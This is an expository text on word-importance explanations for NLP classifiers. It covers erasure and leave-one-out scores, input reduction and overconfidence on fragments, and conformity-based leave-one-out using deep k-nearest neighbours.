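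When the model misclassifies a review, confidence leave-one-out scores words by their support for the predicted class, while the erasure score uses the correct class. Suppose the model labels a negative review positive because of the word "revelatory". Confidence leave-one-out would give the word a positive score because it supports the prediction, but the erasure score would be negative because the word counts against the correct label.

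Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained the same three kinds of model on SST with five classes. Accuracy on sentences was 0.526 for the bidirectional LSTM, 0.501 for the LSTM and 0.453 for the plain recurrent network, each a few points higher than in the 2015 study. The highest-scoring words were mostly strong sentiment words:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
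| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.74 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

They infer that the bidirectional LSTM is most sensitive to sentiment words and again suggest gates as the reason. But the scores also depend on how confident each model was before erasure. In a two-class model, a word that lowers the logit difference by 2 scores 6.2 if the difference starts at 5, but only 3.2 if it starts at 1. A more confident model would therefore get higher scores even if the word had the same effect on its logits. The score of 104 for "masterpiece" could come largely from a few texts on which the bidirectional LSTM was almost certain.

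In another experiment, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased single components of word embeddings instead of whole words. In GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, component 31 dominated in almost all of the eight language tasks. When they removed it and retrained the networks, component 26 became dominant. After they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop. Accuracy at tagging parts of speech, for instance, went from 91.2% to 91.4%. An erasure score measures how much one trained network depends on a feature, and a network trained without that feature may do just as well.

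### Words with negative importance

Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model gave the correct label a higher probability without them. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky saw this as a tool for error analysis and published long lists of such words for each model. These examples come from the bidirectional LSTM:

| Word | Score | Correct label | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| revelatory | −0.90 | negative | "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" |
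| shame | −0.84 | positive | the film "evokes shame among all who are party to it" |
| bonehead | −0.82 | very positive | "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" |
| enjoying | −0.81 | negative | "i should be enjoying this" |
| best | −0.80 | negative | the best way to enjoy the film is to lower one's expectations |
| pleasing | −0.72 | negative | "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" |

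From these lists they identified four patterns of failure:

- **Sentiment words that describe the story.** "Shame" is what the film makes people feel, and the reviewer admires it for that. "Happy" in "happy ending" is likewise not a verdict on the film.
- **Words whose usual sentiment is reversed by the context.** "Bonehead" is normally an insult, but "the smartest bonehead comedy" is a compliment.
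- **Unreal or ironic statements.** "I should be enjoying this" implies that the reviewer isn't, and "the best way" introduces a joke at the film's expense.
- **Concessions.** The reviewer grants that one performance is "revelatory" but still finds the film flat. To get this right, a model has to work out which part of the sentence carries the overall judgement.

These diagnoses are plausible and more useful to a developer than another list of words like "masterpiece". However, the patterns come from reading the most extreme cases, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did not count how many words fit each pattern or how often the models handled similar sentences correctly. A stronger test would be to write new sentences that follow a suspected pattern, as Wallace and colleagues later did by inserting "terribly" before words of praise.

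### Model error or method error?

A word can have a negative score whether or not the model classified the original sentence correctly. The score of −0.90 for "revelatory" would result if erasing the word raised the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.79, which would probably mean that the erasure corrected a mistake. It would also result from a rise from 0.60 to 0.95, in which case the model was already right. Distinguishing these cases requires the original prediction as well as the score.

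"Revelatory" is still a plausible source of model error. Removing it leaves a grammatical sentence that still calls the film flat, so the correct label should stay the same. If the model's confidence in that label then rises sharply, the model was probably giving too much weight to the praise.

"Captivating" is harder to explain. It has negative importance in all three models in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", a favourable sentence that fits none of the four patterns. This is probably because there are five classes. The correct label is "positive", and "captivating" may have pushed the models towards "very positive". The bidirectional LSTM's score of −0.76 would result if removing the word raised the probability of "positive" from 0.29 to 0.74. The model would then have correctly treated the word as favourable but overshot the label by one grade. With only two classes, the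 word would presumably have had positive importance.

In other cases, erasing the word changes the correct answer. One very positive review calls a film good but "not a classic", and "not" has a score of −0.74. Without "not", the review calls the film a classic, so a competent model should become more confident that it is very positive. The plain network's list also includes "hmm" and "brimful", each the only word in its text. Erasing either word leaves only a full stop, which the network apparently classifies as neutral, the correct label for both original texts.

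Some erasures also leave broken sentences, such as "i should be this". Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, argue that such out-of-distribution inputs distort importance scores because networks tend to be less confident about them. In their example, "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the predicted class's probability from 0.979 to 0.890. This effect would usually inflate positive scores, but it can produce negative ones when the model is confidently wrong. If the correct label has a probability of 0.001 and the model gives all five classes a probability of 0.2 on the broken sentence, the erased word would score −0.77. That would be about the fifteenth most negative score on the bidirectional LSTM's list, even though the erasure gave the model no useful information.

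The label can also be questionable. One sentence praises actors who are "so terrific at conveying their young angst" that the audience feels for them, but its label in SST is neutral. "Terrific" has negative importance in both the LSTM and the plain network, and many readers would also count the word as evidence against a neutral label.

A negative score can therefore come from the model, the method or the label. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan described a similar problem with evaluating explanations in general in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). None of the empirical tests they considered could separate faults in the model from faults in the explanation method or artefacts of altering the input. The erasure lists are best used to find sentences worth investigating. A developer could then check the original prediction, replace the word instead of erasing it, and try similar sentences.

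### Derivatives, erasure and the missing test of faithfulness

The objection to derivatives is partly fair. First-derivative saliency approximates the score as linear only near the actual input. This becomes a problem when someone reads a derivative as a word's total contribution, as the plain network's map for the "though" sentence shows. Erasure avoids the problem by measuring an actual change in the output.

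Erasure scores also have a sign, which can show that a word counts against the label. In the very positive sentence "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", "difficult" has an erasure score of −0.72. Arras, Montavon and colleagues applied squared derivatives to the bidirectional LSTM released with the 2015 study, and "difficult" received a fairly high score in the same sentence. Because squares can't be negative, that score gave no indication that the word might count against the label.

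Erasing one word at a time still misses redundancy between words. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore looked for the smallest set of words whose joint removal changes the prediction. Trying every combination would take too long, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for changing the label, with a larger reward when it removed fewer words. They applied this to hotel reviews, with separate classifiers for aspects such as rooms and service. The method removed more words for a bidirectional LSTM than for a memory network, which uses attention, and for the LSTM it sometimes deleted passages about the wrong aspect. They took this as evidence that the memory network was the better classifier. It could also mean that the search worked less well on the LSTM, since the second model finds only approximate solutions.

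Neither study measured faithfulness. The 2015 study only inspected a few heatmaps by eye, as Arras and colleagues noted when they reported quantitative tests in 2019. The erasure study reports many more numbers, but they are the importance scores. It did not compare erasure with derivatives or random scores, or test either method on a model whose reasoning was already known.

In the 2015 study, Li and colleagues also tried a third measure, the squared difference between each word's embedding and the average embedding of the sentence. This measure highlighted the sentiment words well too, even though it uses neither the hidden layers nor the prediction. A map can therefore look convincing without containing any information about how the network combined the words.

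## Removing unimportant words until almost nothing is left

If an importance map is right about which words matter, it should be possible to remove the low-scoring words without changing the prediction, and the remaining words should look like reasons for it. Feng and colleagues tested this with input reduction, which removes as many words as it can while keeping the prediction the same. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had earlier searched for the fewest words whose removal changes the prediction.

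### Input reduction step by step

1. The model makes a prediction for the full text. This is the prediction to preserve, whether or not it is correct.
2. Gradient × input gives each remaining word an importance score.
3. The procedure deletes the word with the lowest score and runs the model on the rest.
4. If the prediction is the same, the procedure returns to step 2 and computes new scores. If the prediction has changed, it puts the last word back and stops.

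In the toy model of "a terribly charming film", "a" and "film" have scores of zero, so the procedure removes them first. It then removes "terribly", which has a lower score than "charming". Only "charming" is left, with a confidence of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for the full sentence. This is sensible because "charming" is the word that makes the sentence positive.

The basic procedure can stop too early, because deleting the lowest-scoring word may change the prediction when deleting the second-lowest would not. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once and tries deleting any of the five lowest-scoring words from each. The beam size for a text of $L$ words is $\max(1, \min(5, L-3))$, which is five for texts of eight or more words and one for texts of four or fewer. Larger beams gave comparable results.

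The procedure deletes the word with the lowest score, meaning the most negative rather than the closest to zero, so it favours deletions that make the model more confident. High confidence at the end is therefore partly a result of how the procedure chooses words to delete. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the absolute value of gradient × input, so it first removes the words with scores closest to zero.

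### One-word questions

The main experiments were not on sentiment. Feng and colleagues chose three tasks with two inputs each, and shortened only one of the inputs:

- **Question answering (SQuAD).** The model reads a paragraph and a question, and picks out a passage of the paragraph as the answer. Only the question gets shorter.
- **Textual entailment (SNLI).** The model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Only the hypothesis gets shorter.
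- **Visual question answering (VQA).** The model answers a question about a picture. Only the question gets shorter.

Feng and colleagues picked these tasks because a person obviously needs more than a word or two to answer a question. Sentiment, however, can be clear from a single word such as "charming", and the people who rated phrases for SST also rated single words. Feng and colleagues report similar results on IMDB reviews but give no figures.

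On average, the shortened text had 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs instead of a lighting system. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model classified this as a contradiction. It did the same when the hypothesis was only "dancing", though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. A person would more likely say that the premise entails "dancing".

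To check whether the remaining words lack information, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the original versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw the original and two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, and chose the shortened version they preferred.

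| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

The F1 score for SQuAD gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. People did much worse on reduced questions and, except on VQA, showed little or no preference for them over questions with words cut at random. The comparison with the model is not entirely fair, because the model had answered all of these examples correctly and input reduction does not allow its answer to change, so its accuracy on the reduced versions had to be 100%.

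The reduced hypotheses in SNLI also kept some information about the correct label. If people's answers had been unrelated to the correct label, their accuracies on the three classes would have added up to about 100%. They added up to 141%, compared with 208% for the original hypotheses. The evidence that the remaining words are meaningless is much stronger for SQuAD.

### Confidence without information

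Feng and colleagues attribute the results partly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answers of real examples, but never for having low confidence on fragments. Softmax also divides all of the probability among the available classes, even if none fits. Researchers in image recognition had already described "rubbish examples", such as pure noise, which a person would not assign to any class but a network may classify with high confidence. Input reduction produces rubbish examples from real questions by removing one word at a time.

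Overfitting is a possible cause, because late in training a network can keep making its probabilities more extreme without becoming more accurate. Feng and colleagues tested this by running input reduction on copies of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not solve the problem. They argue that temperature scaling would not solve it either, because it does not target particular inputs.

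A rival explanation is that the leftover words are real clues to the right answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used a similar procedure to keep only 5% of the pixels in each picture from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. People could not make sense of what remained, but the networks classified it as accurately as the full pictures, with slightly higher average confidence. New networks trained only on such pixels did almost as well on pixel subsets from the test pictures, so the pixels contained patterns that really do predict the class in this dataset. Carter and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues did not check whether the same is true of their leftover words.

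One of Feng and colleagues' own results suggests that reduced SNLI hypotheses may still contain wording that predicts the label. They gave 150 of them to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time. If the fragments had only exploited accidents in one network, the second would probably have agreed much less often. SNLI hypotheses are also known to contain wording that lets a model learn to classify them without the premises. The pixel subsets transferred far less well. One network classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but three others reached only 26% to 29% on them.

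Both explanations can be true, since a model can learn a real but superficial clue and also be too confident in it. The remedy for overconfidence is to change how the model is trained, but superficial clues call for better data.

For SQuAD and VQA, a simpler explanation may be that the paragraph or picture, which stays complete, suggests one answer so strongly that the model can give it with almost no question. In that case, "did" is just the last word left in the question and is not evidence for "Colorado Springs experiments". Running the model with an empty question would help test this.

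### A map that shifts after one deletion

Input reduction also showed that the importance maps were unstable. Another SQuAD paragraph is about a QuickBooks contest in which a coffee company won a free commercial. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the procedure deleted "contest", "advertisement" was the most important word on the leave-one-out map. The procedure then deleted "QuickBooks", which had the lowest score. On the new map, "advertisement" was the least important word, so the procedure deleted it next, and the model's answer stayed the same.

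Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. The term refers to how much the gradient itself changes, which can be a lot even when the output barely moves. The sentence "a charming film, not bad" illustrates this. Let $b$ and $n$ be the gates of "bad" and "not", and let "charming" always be present and contribute 3 to the positive logit:

$$s = 3 - 4b + 4nb$$

"Bad" lowers the logit by 4 unless "not" cancels it. The full sentence has a logit of 3 and a confidence of 0.953. Deleting "bad" changes neither, so its score is zero. Deleting "not" lowers the logit to −1 and the confidence to 0.269, so "not" has the highest logit score, 4, compared with 3 for "charming". But once "bad" is deleted, "not" has nothing to negate and its score drops to zero, even though deleting "bad" did not change the output.

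Both maps of this sentence are accurate, so a shifting map does not prove that the method or the model is at fault. Some shifts are expected when words depend on each other. The QuickBooks example is harder to defend, because "free advertisement" still specifies what the company won after the sponsor's name is gone. In either case, a map applies only to the exact text it was computed for.

### When leave-one-out exposes the fault and when it hides it

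A SQuAD paragraph about two American football teams says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The table shows one question as its words are removed. The model answers "Stanford University" at every step, and has separate confidences for the first and last words of that answer.

| Question | Confidence, first word | Confidence, last word | Deleted next |
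|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

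The question stops making sense once "Broncos", the first word removed, is gone, because no other word identifies the team. But the model's confidence hardly changes until "Where" is deleted. Leave-one-out on the full question would give "Broncos" a score of −0.02 or 0.01, depending on which confidence it uses, and the word would not be highlighted on the map. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model is at fault and that leave-one-out would reveal this. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the map would be faithful but implausible.

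This is correct, but the score only compares the question with a version that names no team. A model might default to Stanford when the name is missing but answer "San Jose State" when the question is about the Panthers. That model would be using the team's name, yet "Broncos" would still have a score near zero. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would distinguish it from a model that ignores the name.

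Leave-one-out does not detect a fault that appears only after several deletions. The QuickBooks question has ten tokens, counting the question mark, so there are 1,023 ways to delete one or more of them, and leave-one-out tests only ten. A developer who saw the high score for "advertisement" near the start of the reduction would be reassured that the model was relying on a relevant word, and would not find out that the model gives the same answer when "advertisement", "contest" and "QuickBooks" are all missing.

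Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, derive a bound that separates the effects of single words from those of their interactions. If the importance scores correctly limit the harm of each single deletion, then deleting a set $D$ of $q$ words increases the model's loss by at most

$$C \sum_{i \in D} s_i + \gamma\, \frac{q(q-1)}{2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, $C$ is a constant that converts scores to loss, and $\gamma$ is the most that any pair of words can add through interaction. The fraction is the number of pairs of deleted words. Ten deleted words form 45 pairs, so even if all ten scores are close to zero, the bound allows an increase of $45\gamma$.

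Leave-one-out measures whether a word is necessary when all the others are present, while input reduction finds a set of words that is sufficient without the others. The two methods can pick out completely different words. If either "charming" or "delightful" alone is enough for a confident prediction, neither is necessary. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, turned sufficiency into an explanation method that searches for minimal sets of inputs on which the model reaches the same decision. By contrast, the toolkit *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019) classes input reduction as an adversarial attack because the remaining words are usually nonsensical. Both uses are reasonable, because a sufficient set correctly shows which words are enough for the model's prediction, but not necessarily which words drove the prediction on the full text.

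### Training the model to be uncertain

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence by further training on the reduced examples. They measured uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same amount. With three classes, the maximum is 1.10. The fine-tuning maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

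The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary examples $x$, and the second rewards uncertainty on reduced examples $\tilde{x}$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two of reduced ones.

| Task | Model accuracy, before → after | Mean reduced length, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 words |
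| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 words |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 words |

After fine-tuning, the models kept their accuracy, and the reduced inputs grew longer. One input that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", at a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not have this effect, so it matters which fragments the model is trained to be less confident about.

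The longer reduced inputs are weak evidence on their own, because the training directly penalises confidence on very short ones. The repeated human tests are more informative. On SQuAD, people's score on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below the 80.58 for full questions. On VQA, it rose from 40.60% to 51.85%. The changes on SNLI were small, and accuracy on neutral examples fell slightly, from 52.66% to 50.50%.

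Fine-tuning produces a different model, whose maps may be more sensible, but it does not explain the original model's predictions. Fine-tuning therefore helps a developer who can retrain a model before release, but not an auditor who has to explain a decision the original model has already made.

### Pretrained transformers and large language models

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, ran a similar test on sentiment with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They deleted the half of each SST-2 sentence with the lowest gradient × input scores, whether or not this changed the prediction. Their test therefore measures how often the prediction stays the same, whereas input reduction keeps it the same by design. RoBERTa kept its prediction for 82.5% of the sentences. For example, it classified both "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise"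 and the shortened version, "a–n won do to franchise", as negative with 99.96% confidence. Confidence averaged 99.13% across all the ways they scrambled or cut the SST-2 sentences, compared with 99.75% on the originals.

They argue that a reliable model would agree with its original predictions only at chance level, which is 50% for two classes. That standard seems too strict for sentiment, since half a sentence is often enough to judge it. A RoBERTa model they trained only on sentences with shuffled words classified 91.97% of ordinary SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 94.04% after normal training, so individual words evidently carry most of the information SST-2 requires. Even so, it is hard to justify near-certainty about "a–n won do to franchise".

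Gupta and colleagues also tested remedies. On an entailment dataset, three methods of calibrating confidence, including temperature scaling, made almost no difference to how often predictions stayed the same. Entropy training reduced agreement on invalid inputs to an average of 35%, but sometimes lowered accuracy on normal text by more than a point. The researchers got the best balance by adding a class for invalid inputs. On SST-2, the resulting model recognised 96.35% of the invalid inputs and had an accuracy of 92.78% on normal sentences. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold, without retraining, identified only 35.79% of the invalid inputs.

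The gradient itself can cause input reduction to leave nonsensical words. Wang and colleagues combined a BERT sentiment classifier with a small second network designed to dominate the gradients but not the predictions. The combined model agreed with the original on 99% of predictions, but input reduction kept irrelevant words. This is less of a concern for Feng and colleagues' results, because exhaustive deletion selected the same words.

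The closest tests on large language models measure changes in the output rather than in softmax confidence. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened the worked examples in prompts for translating programming instructions into logical formulas. Their algorithm deletes large chunks first and then smaller ones, keeping a deletion only if the formulas stay the same. Across six models, it removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, with individual runs ranging from 38.4% to 87.3%. The remaining text was mostly labels and logical expressions, which make sense for the task. One likely reason is that every part of the formulas has to stay the same, while a classifier only has to pick the same class.

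Raiyan and colleagues tested sentiment classification by scoring words with a separate BERT model and giving OpenAI's o3-mini only part of each text. o3-mini's accuracy was about 95.5% on full texts, 93.2% on the highest-scoring half, 88.6% on a random half and 62.6% on the lowest-scoring half. The low-scoring words were mostly expendable in this test, although the scores reflect how BERT uses the words rather than how o3-mini does.

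*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words from questions by part of speech, regardless of their importance. Accuracy fell across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collapsed when little more than nouns and numbers remained. Input reduction, by contrast, finds much shorter inputs that preserve an answer because it searches for them one example at a time.

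Unlike an ordinary classifier, a model that answers in words can ask what a question means. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the key name or phrase from 142 factual questions, much as input reduction removed "Broncos". For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five language models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. The models expressed doubt in 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

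## Replacing softmax confidence with agreement among nearest neighbours

Input reduction showed that softmax confidence can stay high when almost nothing is left of a text, so the fall in confidence after a deletion may be a poor measure of how much the deleted word mattered. Wallace and colleagues, who had all worked on the input reduction study, therefore kept leave-one-out but measured certainty by conformity, the share of a text's nearest training examples that have the predicted class. They compared the resulting maps with those of the two baselines on the two-class version of SST.

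### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Conformity comes from an algorithm that Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, developed for image classifiers. The algorithm leaves the trained network unchanged and alters only the way it makes predictions. For text, it works as follows:

1. Run every training example through the network. Store the vector that each layer produces, together with the class the network predicts for that example.
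2. Run the new text through the network and take its vector at each layer.
3. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose stored vectors are closest to the new one.
4. Predict the class that is most common among these neighbours. The share of neighbours with that class is the conformity.

The vectors at a given layer must have the same length for every text, so Wallace and colleagues used the final state of each LSTM layer and, for the convolutional network, the largest value of each filter. Their bidirectional LSTM has three LSTM layers and two ordinary layers, so each prediction uses 5 × 75 = 375 neighbours. The convolutional network has four layers, so each prediction uses 300. A training sentence can count more than once if it is close to the new text at several layers.

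Conformity leave-one-out uses the same formula as confidence leave-one-out, with the conformity $c$ in place of the softmax confidence:

$$g(w_i) = c(y \mid x) - c(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Suppose 360 of the 375 neighbours of "a terribly charming film" are positive, giving a conformity of 0.96. If deleting "charming" reduces the number of positive neighbours to 105, the conformity falls to 0.28 and the word scores 0.68. If deleting "a" changes the set of neighbours but 360 are still positive, "a" scores zero, because the score depends only on the neighbours' classes.

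The method needs more computation than ordinary leave-one-out. A 20-word sentence requires 21 runs of the LSTM, each with a neighbour search at five layers, for a total of 105 searches. Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search to save time, but Wallace and colleagues used an exact one because they wanted accurate maps.

Conformity should give better maps because a prediction scores high only if the neighbours largely agree at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel tested a related score, credibility, which is the share of held-out examples with at least as many disagreeing neighbours as the new input. On images unlike the training data, either distorted or from unfamiliar classes, credibility was below 10%, while softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%.

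It is less certain that conformity works as well on sentences with a word missing. Wallace and colleagues used the share of neighbours that agree with the prediction, which ignores distance. A meaningless fragment may be far from every training sentence, but it still has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, and these could all be positive. Wallace and colleagues left the question of whether the robustness found on images extends to explanations to future work.

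### Almost the same accuracy

Replacing softmax with nearest neighbours barely affected accuracy. Wallace and colleagues tested both networks on SST and four other datasets, which cover customer reviews (CR), question topics (TREC), positive and negative opinions (MPQA), and subjective and objective sentences (SUBJ).

| Dataset | LSTM, softmax | LSTM, neighbours | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, neighbours |
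|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 86.7% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| CR | 82.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| TREC | 91.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| MPQA | 88.9% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| SUBJ | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. On SNLI, the entailment dataset, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 81.0%. A developer could therefore replace softmax with the neighbour classifier and lose almost no accuracy, although the neighbour classifier has to store vectors and search them for every prediction.

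### Fewer highlighted words

Wallace and colleagues counted how many words each method highlighted in the SST test sentences, which average 20.23 words by their count. As before, a highlighted word is one with at least 5% of the sentence's total importance.

| Method | Highlighted words per sentence | Share of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 5.32 | 26% |
| Confidence leave-one-out | 5.79 | 29% |
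| Conformity leave-one-out | 3.65 | 18% |

They also published maps of three sentences, all favourable:

- "An intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash." Both baselines highlighted "fiction" and "clash".
- "Schweiger is talented and terribly charismatic." Both baselines highlighted "terribly", and the confidence map marked it as evidence against the positive class.
- "Diane Lane shines in Unfaithful." Both baselines highlighted "Unfaithful", which is only the title of the film.

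Conformity leave-one-out gave "clash", "terribly" and "Unfaithful" no importance. Wallace and colleagues conclude that it has much higher precision than the baselines and slightly lower recall, meaning it rarely highlights an irrelevant word but sometimes misses a relevant one.

The three maps make the baselines look more cluttered than they usually are. In these examples, both baselines highlighted almost half the words, compared with 26% and 29% over the whole test set. One likely reason is that the sentences have only five to eight words. The average word has 20% of the importance in a five-word sentence but only 5% in a 20-word sentence, so words in short sentences pass the 5% threshold much more often.

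Precision and recall also require a standard for which words are relevant, which here is what people perceive as sentiment. The comparison therefore tests plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Wallace and colleagues mainly inspected maps because there was no standard way to evaluate explanations.

### The "terribly" experiment

To check whether "terribly charismatic" was an isolated case, Wallace and colleagues took positive SST reviews containing "great" and replaced that word with "terribly awesome", "terribly wonderful" or "terribly impressive". This produced 66 edited reviews. For each method, they ranked the words in each review from the most negative score to the most positive and averaged the rank of "terribly".

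| Method | Mean rank of "terribly" (1 = most negative) |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.1 |
| Confidence leave-one-out | 1.68 |
| Conformity leave-one-out | 7.9 |

The baselines thus nearly always ranked "terribly" as the most negative word, or close to it, although the word strengthens the praise. Wallace and colleagues see this as a general bias of confidence-based methods toward scoring a word by its usual sentiment instead of its meaning in context.

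The mean rank of 7.9 does not show that conformity leave-one-out recognised "terribly" as an intensifier. In a 20-word sentence, the middle rank is 10.5, and a word with a strong positive score would rank close to 20. The result better fits the maps, where "terribly" had no importance. Many words in a review may also have a conformity score of exactly zero, in which case the rank of "terribly" depends partly on how one breaks ties.

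A more basic question is whether the baselines were wrong. The toy model from earlier, in which "terribly" is worth −2 by itself and the combination "terribly charming" adds 3, shows that leave-one-out can take context into account. It gives "terribly" a positive score in that model. If the interaction adds only 1, the logit becomes

$$s = -2t + 3c + tc$$

"A terribly charming film" then has a logit of 2 and a confidence of 0.881. Without "terribly", the logit is 3 and the confidence is 0.953, so the word scores −0.072. The sign depends on how strongly the classifier has learned the combination:

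| Interaction | Confidence, full sentence | Confidence without "terribly" | Score of "terribly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| +2 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.881 | 0.953 | −0.072 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.953 | −0.222 |

With an interaction of 1, the classifier has partly learned that "terribly" is less damaging before "charming", but it still treats the word as negative. A score of −0.072 is therefore faithful to the classifier but implausible as a reading of the sentence. Gradient × input on the confidence also gives a negative score, −0.105.

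The LSTM in the experiment probably had the same defect. Deleting "terribly" from "a terribly wonderful film" leaves "a wonderful film", an ordinary phrase, so an out-of-distribution input is unlikely to explain the result. If the LSTM is more confident without "terribly", it treats the word as evidence against the positive class. A developer could check this by replacing "terribly" with "very". If the confidence rises again, the fault is in the classifier, and a map that leaves "terribly" blank would hide it.

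A result on a network that reads single characters supports this interpretation. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber report on the paper's companion website, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors for Interpretable NLP*, that the question mark had a strongly negative score. The score seemed implausible because a question mark expresses no opinion, but when they checked the data, they found that question marks often occur in negative reviews.

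### Explaining a different classifier

Conformity leave-one-out explains the neighbour classifier, which may decide differently from the softmax classifier. The softmax layer uses only the last hidden layer's vector, whereas conformity weights all five layers equally. If deleting a word changed the class of all 75 neighbours at the last layer and of none at the others, conformity would fall by only 75/375 = 0.20, even though the softmax prediction might well change.

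The two classifiers can have similar accuracy and still disagree on individual sentences. On SST, the LSTM misclassifies 13.3% of the sentences with softmax and 13.4% with neighbours, so the classifiers would disagree on 26.7% of the sentences if their errors did not overlap. The true figure is probably much lower, because both use the same network and the stored classes are the network's own predictions.

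In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease trained simple classifiers, including one based on nearest neighbours, on the representations of language models. The neighbour classifier's accuracy was within about one point of the original model's on a dataset of toxic statements and on a version of SNLI. Su and colleagues still say that its explanations are faithful only to the neighbour classifier, because the original model decides differently.

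This is not a problem if the developer deploys the neighbour classifier, as Wallace and colleagues propose, but it affects how to read their comparison. The "terribly" experiment compares explanations of two classifiers, so the neighbour classifier could itself be less sensitive to "terribly" than the softmax classifier. In that case, all three maps could be faithful to the classifiers they explain.

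### Why counting neighbours may produce sparse maps

The low number of highlighted words may also result from counting neighbours, whereas softmax confidence changes at least slightly with almost every deletion. Dividing each change by the total for the sentence can make tiny changes look important. If the falls in confidence add up to only 0.001, a word whose deletion lowers the confidence by 0.0001 gets 10% of the total and appears on the map.

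With 375 neighbours, conformity can change only in steps of 1/375, or 0.0027. If a sentence's representation lies in a region where all the training examples are positive, deleting a word can move it a long way without giving it a negative neighbour, and any such deletion scores zero. The resulting saliency map would be sparse whether or not the unhighlighted words affect the softmax classifier. Wallace and colleagues suspect instead that confidence is oversensitive to unimportant changes, which could equally explain why the two methods highlight different numbers of words.

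One way to separate these explanations would be to compare the same number of words from each method, such as the three with the largest scores. Another would be to delete the highlighted words and measure how much the softmax prediction changes.

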